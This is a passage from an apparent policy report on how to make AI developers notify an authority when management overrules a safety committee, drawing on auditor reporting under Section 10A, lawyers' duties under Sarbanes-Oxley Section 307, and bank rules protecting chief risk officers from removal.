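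An auditor that reports a client might expect the client to sue. Section 10A therefore bars private lawsuits over any finding, conclusion or statement in a report that the auditor sends to the SEC. Rule 10A-1 extends this protection to a report that the company forwards with its own notice. But the SEC explained in 1996 that the protection does not cover an auditor that fails to report or does a careless audit. Nothing in Section 10A stops the company from replacing the auditor afterwards.

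The SEC can fine an auditor that wilfully fails to send a required report, along with anyone else who caused the failure, such as a finance director who talked the auditor into staying silent. Before 1995 the SEC could order an auditor to stop breaking the rules but could not fine it in the same kind of proceeding. According to FindLaw's *Greater Use of SEC Enforcement Tool Against Accounting Firms Has Important Consequences*, amendments in 2002 made the whole accounting firm responsible for the duty. The law had previously referred to the individual accountant.

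The SEC brought its first cases against auditors for failing to report illegal acts under Section 10A on 31 October 2000, almost five years after Congress passed the law. One case concerned Solucorp, whose managers had backdated a licensing agreement and counted the fees in an earlier quarter. The auditor knew about the backdating and told the chief financial officer of Solucorp's main operating subsidiary, but he took no further action and gave the accounts a clean audit opinion.

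In 2002 a federal court in New York held that an accountant's duties under Section 10A begin when the accountant learns of information indicating that an illegal act may have occurred. The SEC did not have to show that the accountant had acted fraudulently or recklessly. The court reasoned that if the duties began only once an accountant knew of an actual illegal act, the statute's next step of deciding whether one was likely would have no purpose. The ruling makes it harder for an auditor to defend its silence by claiming it was never sure an illegal act had occurred. The SEC must still show that the auditor's failure was wilful before it can impose the special fine.

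By May 2003 the SEC had filed seven such actions, and six had settled. GAO reported that five of the settlements suspended auditors from practising before the SEC for one to ten years, and the sixth imposed financial penalties.

In a more recent case, the SEC used other laws to punish an auditor's silence. In September 2024 it sued Olayinka Oyebola, a Nigerian accountant, and his firm over a fraud at Tingo, a group of companies that the businessman Mmobuosi Odogwu Banye controlled. The complaint alleged that Oyebola and his firm had "deliberately remained silent" about fake audit reports, according to Bloomberg's *Ex-Tingo Auditor Aided, Concealed Massive Fraud, SEC Claims* (2024). According to the law firm King & Spalding's *SEC Suspends and Federal Court Fines Nigerian Audit Firm and its CEO* (2025), the SEC alleged that they knew the firm's letterhead and his signature on the reports were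 forged, but failed to tell the client's audit committee, the SEC or the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors.

In August 2025 Oyebola and his firm each agreed to pay $100,000, without admitting or denying the allegations. The SEC suspended both from practising before it, and they can apply for reinstatement after six years.

The SEC (2024) described the charges as aiding and abetting fraud. Launch Base Africa's *US SEC Files Heavy Fraud Charges Against Nigerian Accountants Linked to Tingo* (2024) also lists a charge of helping the client lie to another auditor, but does not mention Section 10A. The SEC could rely on fraud law because the client was allegedly deceiving investors. An AI authority would often have no other law to rely on, since a company that overrules its safety committee may not be breaking one. An override statute would therefore need its own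 penalty for failing to report.

The threat of a penalty also depends on how often the regulator imposes one. Cornerstone Research, in *SEC Actions Against Accounting and Auditing Firms and PCAOB Enforcement Activity Fall*, counted ten SEC actions in 2025, only four of which began after Paul Atkins became chair in April. Settlements fell to $31 million from $907 million the year before. Enforcement often dips when an administration changes, but Cornerstone found much less activity in 2025 than in the first years of the two previous chairs. An auditor deciding whether to report an important client may take this decline into account.

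### An auditor can stop before the duty begins

Since 2002 the audit committee, whose members must be independent of management, has appointed the auditor, set its pay and resolved disagreements between the auditor and management. This reduces executives' power over the auditor, but the company still pays the auditor's fees, and an auditor that challenges management may lose them.

A reluctant auditor can use any of the three conclusions to avoid a report. It can judge the illegal act too small to be material, or accept management's promise to fix the problem as timely action. The third conclusion is the weakest part of the test because it depends on what the auditor expects to do. An auditor that has decided to give the client a clean opinion does not expect to depart from its standard report, so it can conclude that it has no duty to report. The auditors most willing to please a client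 are therefore the least likely to report the client. A regulator can challenge their judgment later, as the SEC did in Solucorp, but it will not have received an early warning.

BDO USA, a national audit firm, backed down in this way while auditing General Employment Enterprises, a staffing company. According to the SEC's settlement order, BDO's auditors learned in November 2009 that $2.3 million was unaccounted for. This was about half the company's assets and nearly all its cash. Courthouse News reported that executives gave conflicting explanations, and that deposits totaling the missing amount then arrived from three entities unconnected to the bank that had supposedly held the money.

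BDO wrote a five-page letter demanding that the audit committee investigate. A few days later it withdrew the letter without explanation, according to The Progressive Accountant (2015), and then issued clean opinions. BDO eventually admitted wrongdoing, paid a $1.5 million penalty and gave up about $600,000 in audit fees and interest.

The SEC (2015) presented the case as one about false and misleading audit opinions, but the case also shows why a backup filer may not be enough. A letter demanding an investigation is not a report of the three conclusions, so on these facts the company did not have to notify the SEC, and BDO did not have to report in its place.

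The test is hard to meet even when auditors do their job well. The SEC cites the "high reporting threshold" to explain why it expects only a handful of reports a year. Section 10A already applies to the auditors of Meta and of Google's parent company, Alphabet, because both are public companies, but it would rarely reveal a dispute about AI safety. Overruling an internal committee is not usually illegal. Even a breach of California's AI safety law would have to be material to the accounts of a very large company before the auditor had to report it.

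### Adapting the design to a safety committee

The most useful feature of Section 10A to copy is the report written before the dispute leaves the company. If Northgate's safety committee has to record its objection before the chief executive decides whether to release a model, the company can attach that document to its notice. Committee members then don't have to write an account after being overruled, when they might be tempted to tone it down. The company should still be able to add its reasons for the override, because the chief executive may have been right.

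The order of filing also works well. Northgate would notify the authority and send the committee's chair a copy. If no copy arrived, the chair would have to send the committee's objection to the authority herself. To know whether to file, she would only have to check whether she had received a copy, whereas under the UK insurance rule the committee has to decide that a dispute is serious enough and then ask for a notice. She could truthfully tell her colleagues that the law gave her no choice, which should make filing feel less disloyal.

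An AI statute should leave out the three conclusions. The committee has already judged the risk by objecting, and it has no reason to estimate the effect on Northgate's accounts.

The deadlines need to change because an AI release can do harm within hours, while the illegal act an auditor reports has usually already happened. Suppose Northgate's chief executive overrules the committee on Friday 29 May and releases the model on Monday 1 June. Under Section 10A's deadlines, the company's notice would be due by the end of that Monday and the chair's by the end of Tuesday, after the model was in use. A statute could solve this without a long hold by forbidding the release until the chair has received a copy of the notice. This would give Northgate a reason to file quickly, and the authority would at least know about the dispute before the public could use the model.

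The liability rule is harder to apply to a safety committee. An audit firm usually has other clients, and a suspension threatens its business with all of them. A safety committee member may be an employee who depends on Northgate for her whole income, or a part-time director with no staff. If she faced a large fine for staying silent, she might refuse to serve or avoid recording objections. It would be fairer to penalise her only for wilfully failing to forward an existing document, and to reserve the heavier fine for the company and any manager who pressed her not to send it.

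Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group are employees, so this duty would require them to report on the managers they work for. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, is better placed to take it on because he cannot be a director of the for-profit company, which puts him closer to an auditor's position. But he would need to be told about overrides of the Safety Advisory Group as well as of his own committee.

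An outside assessor would be closer still to an auditor, because it can have other clients and a reputation to protect. OpenAI has agreed to let four such organisations examine its models and monitoring. To act as backup filers, they would need a legal right to see each committee objection when the committee records it. Like auditors, they would still be working by agreement with the company they might have to report.

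Any backup filer would also need protection from lawsuits. For committee members, this should cover claims that they broke a confidentiality agreement, since the objection may contain trade secrets. The authority should keep the notice confidential, at least at first. Publishing the Northgate committee's objection, for example, could show people how to defeat the model's filter.

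## Choosing between internal escalation and outside notice: lawyers under Sarbanes-Oxley Section 307

US law requires less of a company's lawyers than of its auditors. In the earlier example, a manufacturer may have bribed an official, and its auditor had to tell the SEC if the company did not. Suppose an outside lawyer finds evidence of the same bribe while drafting the manufacturer's annual report. She must take it to the company's senior officers and, if they do nothing, to its directors. If the directors do nothing either, she has no duty under the SEC's rule to tell anyone else.

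An AI statute could likewise require a safety committee to take its objection only as far as the board. The lawyers' rule is a useful guide because the SEC first proposed an outside report, then left it out of the final rule.

The rule comes from Section 307 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. *“Minimum Standards” for Lawyers Practicing Before the SEC* (Halper, Hogan and colleagues) traces the idea to a 1996 article, co-written by the law professor Richard Painter, which recommended giving lawyers duties to disclose fraud similar to those Congress had just given auditors. Senators added the wording that became Section 307 hours before the Senate passed its version of the bill. The section ordered the SEC to make lawyers report up the ladder inside the company, but did not mention reports to the SEC.

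### How a lawyer reports up the ladder

The SEC's rule, Part 205, took effect in August 2003. It covers in-house and outside lawyers who represent a public company before the SEC or advise the company on its SEC filings.

A lawyer's duty begins when she becomes aware of "evidence of a material violation" of securities law, of a director's or officer's duties to the company, or of a similar US law. The evidence must be credible, and strong enough that it would be unreasonable for a prudent and competent lawyer not to conclude that a violation is reasonably likely. The double negative gives lawyers some latitude, since two careful lawyers could read the same emails about a bribe and disagree without either breaking the rule. The SEC's *Implementation of Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* (2003) explains that "reasonably likely" means more than a mere possibility, but the violation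 need not be more likely than not. Nearly all the practising lawyers who commented wanted the duty to begin only when a lawyer actually believed there was a violation, but the SEC thought that threshold was too high.

The lawyer in the example must report her evidence at once to the manufacturer's chief legal officer, or to both that officer and the chief executive. The chief legal officer must look into it and, if he determines that there was no violation, tell her why. Unless he reasonably believes there was no violation, he must take all reasonable steps to get the company to make an "appropriate response".

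A response is appropriate if it leaves the lawyer reasonably believing one of the following:

- There is no material violation.
- The company has taken suitable steps to stop, prevent or remedy the violation.
- With the consent of the board or a suitable board committee, the company has had a lawyer review the evidence. It has then either carried out most of that lawyer's recommendations or learned that the lawyer could properly argue a defence.

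The option of arguing a defence is generous to companies. The manufacturer could satisfy it without ever deciding whether anyone paid a bribe. The SEC included it because lawyers feared that the rule would stop them from defending clients under investigation. It required the directors' consent so that a chief legal officer could not end the matter by hiring a more agreeable lawyer. The reporting lawyer also cannot rely on the chief legal officer's assurance alone that nothing happened, because the officer could then close any case by denying it.

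If the lawyer does not get an appropriate response within a reasonable time, she must report the evidence to the board's audit committee. If there isn't one, she must report it to another committee of independent directors, or to the full board if it has no such committee. She can skip the executives if she reasonably believes reporting to them would be futile.

A company can also set up a qualified legal compliance committee before any dispute arises. The committee must include at least one member of the audit committee and at least two other directors who do not work for the company. A lawyer who reports to this committee has done her duty and does not have to judge the company's response. The committee decides whether to investigate and can recommend a remedy by majority vote, but the SEC removed wording that would have let it direct the company to act.

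### Where the duty ends

If the audit committee does nothing about the bribe, the rule requires only that the lawyer explain to the directors and executives why she finds their response inadequate.

She is allowed to go further. Under § 205.3(d)(2), a lawyer may give the SEC confidential information without the company's consent, as far as she reasonably believes necessary, for three purposes:

1. To prevent a material violation likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors.
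2. To prevent the company from committing perjury or a similar deception in an SEC investigation or proceeding.
3. To repair the consequences of a material violation that caused, or may cause, such injury and in which the company used her services.

A lawyer who stays silent in any of these cases does not break the rule. The compliance committee can also choose whether to notify the SEC if the company fails to carry out its recommendations, but an outvoted member cannot use this power alone.

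The SEC's draft rule would have required the chief legal officer to notify the SEC when a company failed to take remedial action that its compliance committee had recommended. This was very close to an override notice, since it applied when a company did not follow its own committee. The SEC dropped the requirement from the final rule "for the time being".

### Noisy withdrawal and the company's report

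The best-known part of the November 2002 draft was noisy withdrawal, which combined a lawyer's resignation with a signal to the SEC. It applied when a lawyer had reported a violation internally without receiving an appropriate response, and reasonably believed the violation was continuing or about to happen and was likely to cause substantial financial injury.

If the manufacturer had been about to file an annual report that hid the bribe, its outside lawyer would have had to resign and tell the SEC within one business day that she had left for "professional considerations". She would also have had to disown any part of the company's filings that she had helped prepare and believed might be misleading. A lawyer employed by the manufacturer could have kept her job, but would have had to disown the filing in the same way. For violations that were already over, these steps would have been optional.

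The SEC would have learned from the resignation notice which company to investigate, but as little as possible of what the client had told its lawyer. The notice did not have to mention a bribe, for example. With a similar override notice, the authority would learn that Northgate's safety committee had lost a dispute, but not that the model's filter fails one time in ten.

In January 2003 the SEC published a second release, also called *Implementation of Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* (2003), which asked for more comments on noisy withdrawal and proposed an alternative. The lawyer would still have to resign, or stop work on the matter if she was an employee, but she would notify only the company. The company would then have two business days to disclose her notice in a public filing. The SEC also raised the threshold, requiring her to conclude there was "substantial evidence"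 of a continuing or imminent violation.

If the company said nothing, the lawyer could tell the SEC but would not have to, whereas Section 10A requires the auditor to report if the company fails to. The difference matters because, as the SEC acknowledged, a company accused of wrongdoing may be less likely to report itself than the departing lawyer would be. The SEC also asked whether a committee of independent directors should be able to block the filing if it decided the lawyer had acted unreasonably. Directors could then have prevented the public from learning of a complaint about their own inaction.

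The SEC did not expect many reports under either version. It estimated about ten a year from roughly 18,200 companies.

### The bar's objections and what became of the proposals

More commenters opposed noisy withdrawal than supported it. Some argued that Congress had authorised only internal reporting. Others said the proposal would conflict with state ethics rules for lawyers, and foreign lawyers feared it would make them break confidentiality laws in their own countries. The American Bar Association warned of "driving a wedge into the attorney-client relationship".

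Supporters answered that the internal duty needed a backstop when a company refused to act. William Simon, one of the commenters, thought the SEC could have demanded considerably more disclosure without harming a company's real interest in confidentiality.

Goldstein (2003), in *They're Here! Sort of*, attributed the SEC's retreat to a "firestorm of controversy" and the tight 180-day deadline Congress had set for issuing rules. Most commenters asked the SEC to postpone the outside report. The SEC did so, and took comments on both versions until 7 April 2003.

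The SEC has adopted neither. Halper and colleagues found in 2022 that it had issued no other rule under Section 307, and the text of Part 205, the SEC's *Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys Appearing and Practicing Before the Commission* (2003), still lists the February 2003 rule as its source. Halper and colleagues also doubt that the SEC can now issue more rules under the section, because the 180 days expired long ago. In 2003 the SEC evidently thought it could still issue rules after the deadline, since it was asking for comments more than two months later.

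### Does outside notice end candour?

The most serious objection was that executives who knew a lawyer might have to alert the SEC could exclude her from sensitive discussions, such as one about a bribe. The SEC recorded this warning from the Attorneys' Liability Assurance Society, which insures law firms. If the warning is right, the SEC receives few extra reports, and the company loses advice that might have stopped the violation. Halper and colleagues gave a similar warning 20 years later, arguing that executives could become more reluctant to seek legal advice if regulators examine it.

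The lawyer's client is the company, so an executive who hides a fraud from its directors is not protecting the company's secrets. This is a good answer to the claim that reporting betrays the client. But executives may still stop talking to lawyers if they care more about their own exposure than about who the client is.

According to commenters, at least four-fifths of US states already allowed or required lawyers to disclose a client's continuing misconduct in some circumstances. The SEC also said it had "seen no evidence" that these state rules had undermined relations between lawyers and clients, but it cited no study that looked for such harm. Most of the rules only permitted disclosure, and a client may be more guarded with a lawyer who must report than with one who is allowed to but probably won't.

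Confidential advice is not always candid, either. In a 2022 speech, *Remarks by Commissioner Lee at PLI’s Corporate Governance*, then SEC commissioner Allison Herren Lee criticised lawyers who start from the answer management wants and reason backwards. She called this conduct far from the norm but said she had seen it several times in 25 years as a securities lawyer. In her view, such advice can also shield executives, because it is risky for the SEC to charge a person who relied on a lawyer.

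### The record of the internal duty

The argument for outside notice is that internal escalation fails when the people at the top are involved in the misconduct. Early cases gave this some support. In a 2007 speech that Lee quoted, the SEC's enforcement director said the agency had recently sued the former general counsels of Apple, McAfee, Monster Worldwide and Comverse over backdated stock options. The SEC alleged that each had altered or fabricated records. A general counsel is usually the chief legal officer, so a lawyer at one of these companies who followed the normal route would have reported the fraud to someone the SEC later accused of it. The lawyer could have gone straight to the directors, but only if they already suspected the general counsel.

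The SEC has hardly enforced the rule. In March 2022, almost 19 years after it took effect, Lee said the agency had "never brought a single case" finding a violation of the reporting duty. She cited a 2012 law review article by John Coffee, who described "total silence on the enforcement front" despite scandals in which lawyers had clearly known of executives' misconduct. A 2022 panel at PLI, which trains lawyers, sorted the SEC's recent suspensions of lawyers into eight kinds of misconduct. The most common was misleading investors, with 46 suspensions, and none of the eight was a failure to report up the ladder. The SEC does not seem to have brought any such cases since.

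This does not prove that lawyers ignore the rule. Lee knew of some who had reported up the ladder, and a few of their reports had led to internal investigations. The SEC may never hear of a report that leads the company to fix the problem, but it may also never hear of a lawyer who stays silent or whose report the directors ignore. When an auditor fails to report, the SEC can at least look for the missing report, because the law required the auditor to send one. Under Part 205, the SEC usually has to uncover the fraud and then prove what a lawyer knew, often from documents the company can claim are privileged.

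An AI authority would have the same difficulty with a duty to report only internally. It could require Northgate's committee to take objections to the board, but without regular inspections it would not know whether the committee had done so.

### Would a safety committee write less frankly?

The SEC's debate over written records is the closest guide to this question. Its draft rule required lawyers to document their reports and the company's responses. The SEC thought that writing down decisions would make people handle disputes more thoughtfully, and that the records would protect lawyers who had done the right thing. It cited a young lawyer who had left his firm in a dispute over a client's disclosures. A court later dismissed him as a defendant in a lawsuit because his notes showed he had taken no part in the fraud.

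Nearly every commenter who addressed the requirement opposed it. They told the SEC that managers would be less honest with a lawyer who was taking notes, and that the file would give people suing the company a "treasure trove of selectively damning evidence". The SEC dropped the requirement, partly because it expected prudent lawyers to put important warnings in writing anyway.

A safety committee's members would face both pressures. A member who expects the authority to read her finding has a reason to state the danger plainly, because a clear objection protects her if the model later causes harm. But she also knows her words could embarrass the company, and her colleagues may ask her to call the filter's failures "an area for improvement". There seems to be no study of which pressure is stronger in an AI company. The answer probably depends on how secure her job is, so protection from dismissal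 matters.

The objection that clients will stop asking for advice is weaker for a safety committee than for a lawyer. A lawyer often depends on what executives choose to tell her, and nobody can make them ask for advice about a bribe. Northgate's committee works largely from tests, and a statute can require the company to run them and submit the results to the committee. The statute can also make a release without review a reportable bypass, so the company could not avoid a notice by leaving the committee out.

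Some harm to candour would remain. An engineer might mention a worrying result in conversation but leave it out of a report, or skip a test whose result could reach the authority. Limiting the notice to overrides would help, because a company that followed its committee's advice would not have to send the finding to anyone. But the committee cannot know which findings management will reject, so members would have to write every serious objection with an outside reader in mind.

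### What becomes of legal privilege

Attorney-client privilege lets a company keep its confidential requests for legal advice, and the advice itself, out of court. Reporting up the ladder does not endanger the privilege, because the information stays with the client. Reporting to a regulator might, because courts may decide that a company that shows a privileged document to one outsider can no longer withhold it from others, including people suing the company.

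The SEC's draft rule would have let a company give the agency information under a confidentiality agreement without waiving privilege as to anyone else. Commenters doubted that the SEC could bind the courts on this point and said most decisions went the other way. The SEC withdrew the clause, but it still makes such agreements and promised to defend them in court.

Much of a safety committee's work should not raise this problem. As Halper and colleagues note, a company's communications with its outside auditor do not have the privilege that protects legal advice, because people generally regard auditors as public watchdogs. An engineer's finding that a filter fails one time in ten is not legal advice either, but companies may try to make it look like legal advice. Northgate could have its lawyers commission the tests, seat its general counsel on the committee and mark every finding as privileged.

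An AI statute could require the committee to record its technical finding separately from any advice about the company's legal position, and only the finding would go to the authority. It could also provide that sending a notice does not waive privilege. That provision would carry more weight if it came from Congress rather than an agency, and a state legislature might not be able to bind the federal courts.

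### When the board does the overruling

Reporting up the ladder works best when someone senior does not know about a problem. If Northgate's chief executive releases a model against the committee's advice without telling the directors, a duty to inform them gives them a chance to stop him. Such a duty might also have alerted OpenAI's whole board to the reported GPT-4 bypass in India.

Internal escalation does nothing when the directors already know about the objection and agree with the chief executive. Suppose Northgate's committee takes its objection to the board, which hears both sides and votes for release. Under a rule like Part 205, the committee would then explain why it still disagreed to the same directors who had just overruled it. The process would end there, with everyone in compliance and the authority unaware of the dispute.

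Internal escalation would have especially few steps at OpenAI. The only body above its Safety and Security Committee is the nonprofit's full board, and most of that board's members are also directors of the company whose releases the committee reviews.

The directors may be right to overrule the committee, and they are responsible for more than safety. But a company's board owes its duties mainly to the company, while strangers would bear much of the harm from a dangerous model. The manufacturer's directors at least answer to the investors whom a hidden bribe would hurt, whereas a hospital has no vote on Northgate's board, even if Northgate's model helps a thief break into the hospital's network.

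A statute could combine internal escalation with outside notice by giving Northgate's board a fixed time, perhaps two business days, to answer the committee's objection before any release. If the directors sided with the committee, there would be no override and nothing to report. If they backed the chief executive or failed to answer, the notice would be due. The fixed time matters because Part 205 allows a "reasonable time" for a response, and a company in a hurry to release a model could argue about what is reasonable until the model was already in use.

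## Guarding against removal of the objector: bank rules on chief risk officers

Suppose the law requires Northgate to report every override, and its chief executive expects the safety committee to vote three to two against the June release. He could overrule the committee, in which case Northgate would have to notify the authority. Or he could replace one of the three objectors in April with someone who supports the release. The committee would then approve it, and Northgate would have no override to report.

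A notice duty may give the chief executive more reason to remove objectors from the committee. Without the duty, he can overrule the committee with little consequence, so he has no strong reason to interfere with its membership. Once overrides must be reported, overruling the committee alerts the regulator to the dispute, while replacing a member looks routine.

Removal can also block a notice that is already due. In the design adapted from Section 10A, the committee's chair sends the objection to the authority if the company does not. If Northgate dismisses her and shuts off her email the day after she records the objection, there is no backup filer. A statute could fix this by leaving the duty with whoever held the post when the committee recorded the objection. That would not help with the April replacement, which happens before the committee has objected to anything.

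Bank regulators have dealt with a similar problem for years. A chief risk officer is the senior executive responsible for independent control of a bank's risks, whose job includes telling colleagues that a profitable business is too dangerous. Several regulators therefore limit how a bank can remove this officer. Their rules differ on who must approve the removal, whether the supervisor and the public are told, and whether the bank must give reasons.

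### How the bank rules compare

The international model comes from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors that agrees on common standards. Its *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015) replaced guidance from 2010, and the current text is in the *Basel Consolidated Guidelines* (2026). Under the principles, the board or its risk committee should approve the dismissal of a chief risk officer, and the bank should disclose the removal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor.

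Under the guidelines, the board or its risk committee should also approve the officer's pay and budget, and she should be able to meet the directors without executives in the room. An officer who suspects that the chief executive wants her gone can then tell the directors, who will decide whether she stays. But the guidelines are not binding until a country adopts them, and each country can modify them.

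Bahrain's central bank (CBB, 2018) added the removal rule to its rulebook almost word for word and made it compulsory. A bank must disclose the removal of its chief risk officer "for any reason" and discuss the reasons with the central bank.

A second Bahraini rule covers more junior staff. The CBB (2011) requires a bank to give written notice, with the reason, when it dismisses or suspends anyone in risk management, compliance, internal audit, anti-money-laundering work or internal Sharia review. Since 2014 the central bank has had an express power to investigate such cases. If it finds "irregularity, misconduct or unfair decisions", it can act against the bank and can decide that the managers responsible are no longer fit for their posts.

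This rule would be useful for AI because a manager can weaken an objector without acting against her directly. At a bank, he can keep the chief risk officer but dismiss the analyst whose figures she relies on. At Northgate, the equivalent would be dismissing the tester who found that the filter fails one time in ten.

The EU has relied on board approval. Article 76(5) of its Capital Requirements Directive bars a bank from removing its head of risk management without the prior approval of "the management body in its supervisory function", meaning the directors when they are overseeing the executives. This wording, reproduced in *Prudential Supervision*, predates a 2024 amendment that appears to keep the protection and extend it to the heads of compliance and internal audit. The approval clause stops a chief executive from acting alone, but it does not require the bank to tell its supervisor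 or the public.

The UK kept the EU's approval requirement after Brexit and combines it with a notification rule. A bank needs the regulators' approval before it appoints a chief risk officer. As the rules stood in 2025, it also had to notify them within seven business days after the officer left and state the reason on a form. If the bank had dismissed the officer, or had other information that cast doubt on her fitness for such a post, it had to warn the regulators as soon as practicable. These rules mainly help regulators keep unsuitable people out of senior jobs. A bank that dismisses an officer for objecting too much files the same form and can use it to blame her.

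In India, a bank's chief risk officer has a fixed term. Under the Reserve Bank of India's governance directions of November 2025, a bank needs its board's approval to transfer or remove the officer before that term ends, and must report the early removal to the Reserve Bank's supervision department. A listed bank must also report any change of chief risk officer to the stock exchanges. The rule does not expressly require reasons or set a deadline for the report.

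In June 2026, the Reserve Bank of India proposed to fill both gaps, publishing draft amendments for comment in *RBI invites comments on Harmonisation and Consolidation of Instructions* (2026). The draft for commercial banks (Reserve Bank of India, 2026) would give a bank five working days to report the early transfer, removal "or exit" of its chief risk officer, with the reasons. Covering exits matters because executives under pressure often resign before they are dismissed. The draft would take effect in January 2027.

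| Rule | Who approves a removal? | Does the supervisor hear? | Must the bank give reasons? | Does the public learn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee guidelines, 2026 | Board or its risk committee | Yes | Yes, to the supervisor | Yes |
| Bahrain | Board or its risk or audit committee | Yes | Yes, to the central bank | Yes |
| EU, Article 76(5) before the 2024 amendment | Board in its supervisory role | The clause does not require it | The clause does not require it | The clause does not require it |
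| UK, 2025 rules | Board | Yes, within seven business days after departure | Yes, to the regulators | A public register shows the departure but not the reason |
| India, November 2025 rules | Board | Yes, with no set deadline | Not expressly | Listed banks tell the stock exchanges |
| India, June 2026 draft | Board | Yes, within five working days | Yes, to the central bank | The draft omits the stock exchange clause |

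India's draft also contains something close to an override rule. If managers want to take a risk against the chief risk officer's advice without adequate safeguards, the decision passes to the next higher authority in the bank, unless the board itself is deciding. The bank must report every such case to the board or its risk committee. The report stays inside the bank, as a lawyer's does under Part 205, but the Reserve Bank of India would learn if the bank then removed the officer early. It could then ask the board for its record of the advice that managers had rejected.

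### US rules on incoming officers

A rule from the OCC (2023), the agency that supervises US national banks, requires 90 days' notice when a bank appoints a senior executive, including a chief risk officer (12 CFR 5.51). Because the notice concerns the person arriving, the rule is not a strong protection against the removal of a chief risk officer.

A bank must give this notice before it appoints a director or senior executive, or moves a senior executive to another senior post. The duty usually applies only if the bank is short of capital or in "troubled condition", for example because examiners have given it one of the two worst ratings. The OCC can reject a candidate who lacks the competence, experience, character or integrity for the job. It can also extend the duty to a bank that is not in trouble.

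So a healthy bank can normally dismiss its chief risk officer without filing anything under this rule. A troubled bank must file before it hires her successor, so the regulator at least learns that she is being replaced. But the notice covers the new officer's record, and the bank does not have to explain why the old one left.

A bill in Congress would have added a duty when the post falls empty. Sean Casten, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, introduced it in June 2023, three months after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. According to Banking Dive, it covered banks with at least $50 billion in assets. The text that Casten reintroduced, the U.S. Congress' *Chief Risk Officer Enforcement and Accountability Act* (2025), sets three deadlines:

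1. Within 24 hours of a vacancy, the company must notify its federal and state regulators.
2. Within seven days, it must send them a plan for finding a well-qualified successor.
3. If the post is still empty after 60 days, it must tell the public, and its total assets may not exceed their level on the day the vacancy began until it fills the post.

The House referred the 2023 bill to its Financial Services Committee the day Casten introduced it. ProPublica's *Chief Risk Officer Enforcement and Accountability Act* (2023) lists no later action, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended. The new version went to the same committee in March 2025, and the bill tracker congress.wiki still showed no progress in April 2026.

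Even if Congress passed the bill, it would do little to protect a chief risk officer whose bank dismissed her for objecting. The deadlines run from a vacancy, so a bank that replaced her the same day with someone more agreeable would have almost nothing to report. The notice also does not have to say why she left. The bill would do more to stop a bank from leaving the post empty, as Silicon Valley Bank did.

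### Silicon Valley Bank's empty post

Laura Izurieta left her job as the bank's chief risk officer in April 2022, and her successor, Kim Olson, joined in late December. Brasseur (2023) reported that senior risk staff held the role's responsibilities in between. The bank failed in March 2023.

The bank's supervisors seem to have known about the gap. Sean Casten's office (2023) said the vacancy broke Federal Reserve rules, but that supervisors decided not to cite the bank for a violation because it was looking for a replacement. Sean Casten's office (2025) repeated the claim when he reintroduced the bill. Casten was promoting the bill, so this account is not neutral, but it weakens the case for the first part of his proposal. If supervisors already knew about the vacancy, a notice within 24 hours would have given them no new information.

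The 60-day limit might have made more difference because it did not depend on a supervisor's judgment. The public notice and the cap on assets would both have applied by the end of June 2022, even if the bank was sincerely searching for a new risk officer. No one can say whether either would have saved the bank, or how much an experienced risk officer would have changed. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the bank pushed Izurieta out for objecting.

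For an AI developer, the equivalent of an asset cap would be a limit on new releases while a seat on the safety committee is empty. Northgate could still sell the models it had already released, but it would have a strong reason to fill the seat. The law would also need a rule on who may fill the seat, or the chief executive could comply by appointing a loyal deputy.

### Paul Moore's dismissal from HBOS

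The British bank HBOS is a closer match for the Northgate example, because the officer it dismissed said he lost his job for objecting. Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk and was responsible for checking that the bank followed its regulator's rules. HBOS dismissed him in late 2004. In written evidence to the House of Commons Treasury Committee in February 2009, he said he had warned the board about the bank's rapid growth and sales culture, and that the chief executive, James Crosby, had then removed him. Moore also said his replacement had a sales background and no experience as a risk manager.

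The regulator at the time, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), heard about the dispute. HBOS commissioned the accounting firm KPMG to investigate Moore's allegations, and the FSA received KPMG's report, which did not support his claim about why he had lost his job. When the allegations became public in 2009, the FSA said that KPMG had investigated them properly and that the FSA itself had raised concerns about the risks of the bank's growth. Crosby, by then the FSA's deputy chairman, denied the allegations and resigned from the regulator. By that time HBOS had nearly collapsed, and a rival, Lloyds TSB, had taken it over.

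The FSA's reliance on KPMG is open to criticism because KPMG was also the bank's auditor. HBOS chose and paid the investigator, so the regulator's most detailed account was one the bank had commissioned. KPMG may still have been right about the dismissal. A bank can have good reasons to replace a risk manager whose warnings later prove correct, and Moore was not a neutral judge of his own case.

A rule that only required HBOS to notify the FSA and give reasons would therefore have added little. The FSA also needed a way to test those reasons. It could have interviewed Moore's staff and compared his warnings with the board's minutes, or chosen its own investigator. An AI statute could make the reasons easier to test by letting the departing member send her own statement directly to the authority, and by voiding any severance agreement that forbids it.

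### The dismissal of the inspectors general

A duty to give reasons also fails if the person who can remove the official ignores it. US inspectors general investigate waste and misconduct inside federal agencies, and the president can dismiss them. According to Law & Crime, Congress tightened the conditions in 2022, after President Trump dismissed inspectors general in his first term citing only a loss of confidence. The president must now give Congress "detailed and case-specific reasons" 30 days before a removal takes effect.

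On 24 January 2025, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general without first notifying Congress. They received identical two-sentence emails citing "changing priorities", TribLive reported. Their agencies then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings, according to Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, a summary of the lawsuit that eight of them filed in February. The government argued that the president did not have to show cause or wait 30 days.

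Judge Ana Reyes ruled in September 2025 that Trump had broken the statute, but she refused to reinstate the eight inspectors general. To get an injunction, they had to show irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not later make good. The statute entitled them to only 30 more days in office, and Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her finding that their "inability to perform their duties for 30 days is not irreparable harm". CBS News noted that Trump could have dismissed them again after giving Congress proper notice and a rationale.

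The inspectors general had also asked for back pay. Reyes postponed that question and the rest of the case until the Supreme Court had decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a dispute over the president's power to remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission. The ruling established that the dismissals were unlawful but gave the inspectors general no immediate remedy. Trump had meanwhile nominated successors at four of the eight agencies.

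Part of the difficulty would not arise with a company. The Constitution may limit how far Congress can restrict the president's power to dismiss officials, but Northgate's chief executive has no constitutional power to dismiss staff. An authority can also fine a company, which is hardly an option against a president.

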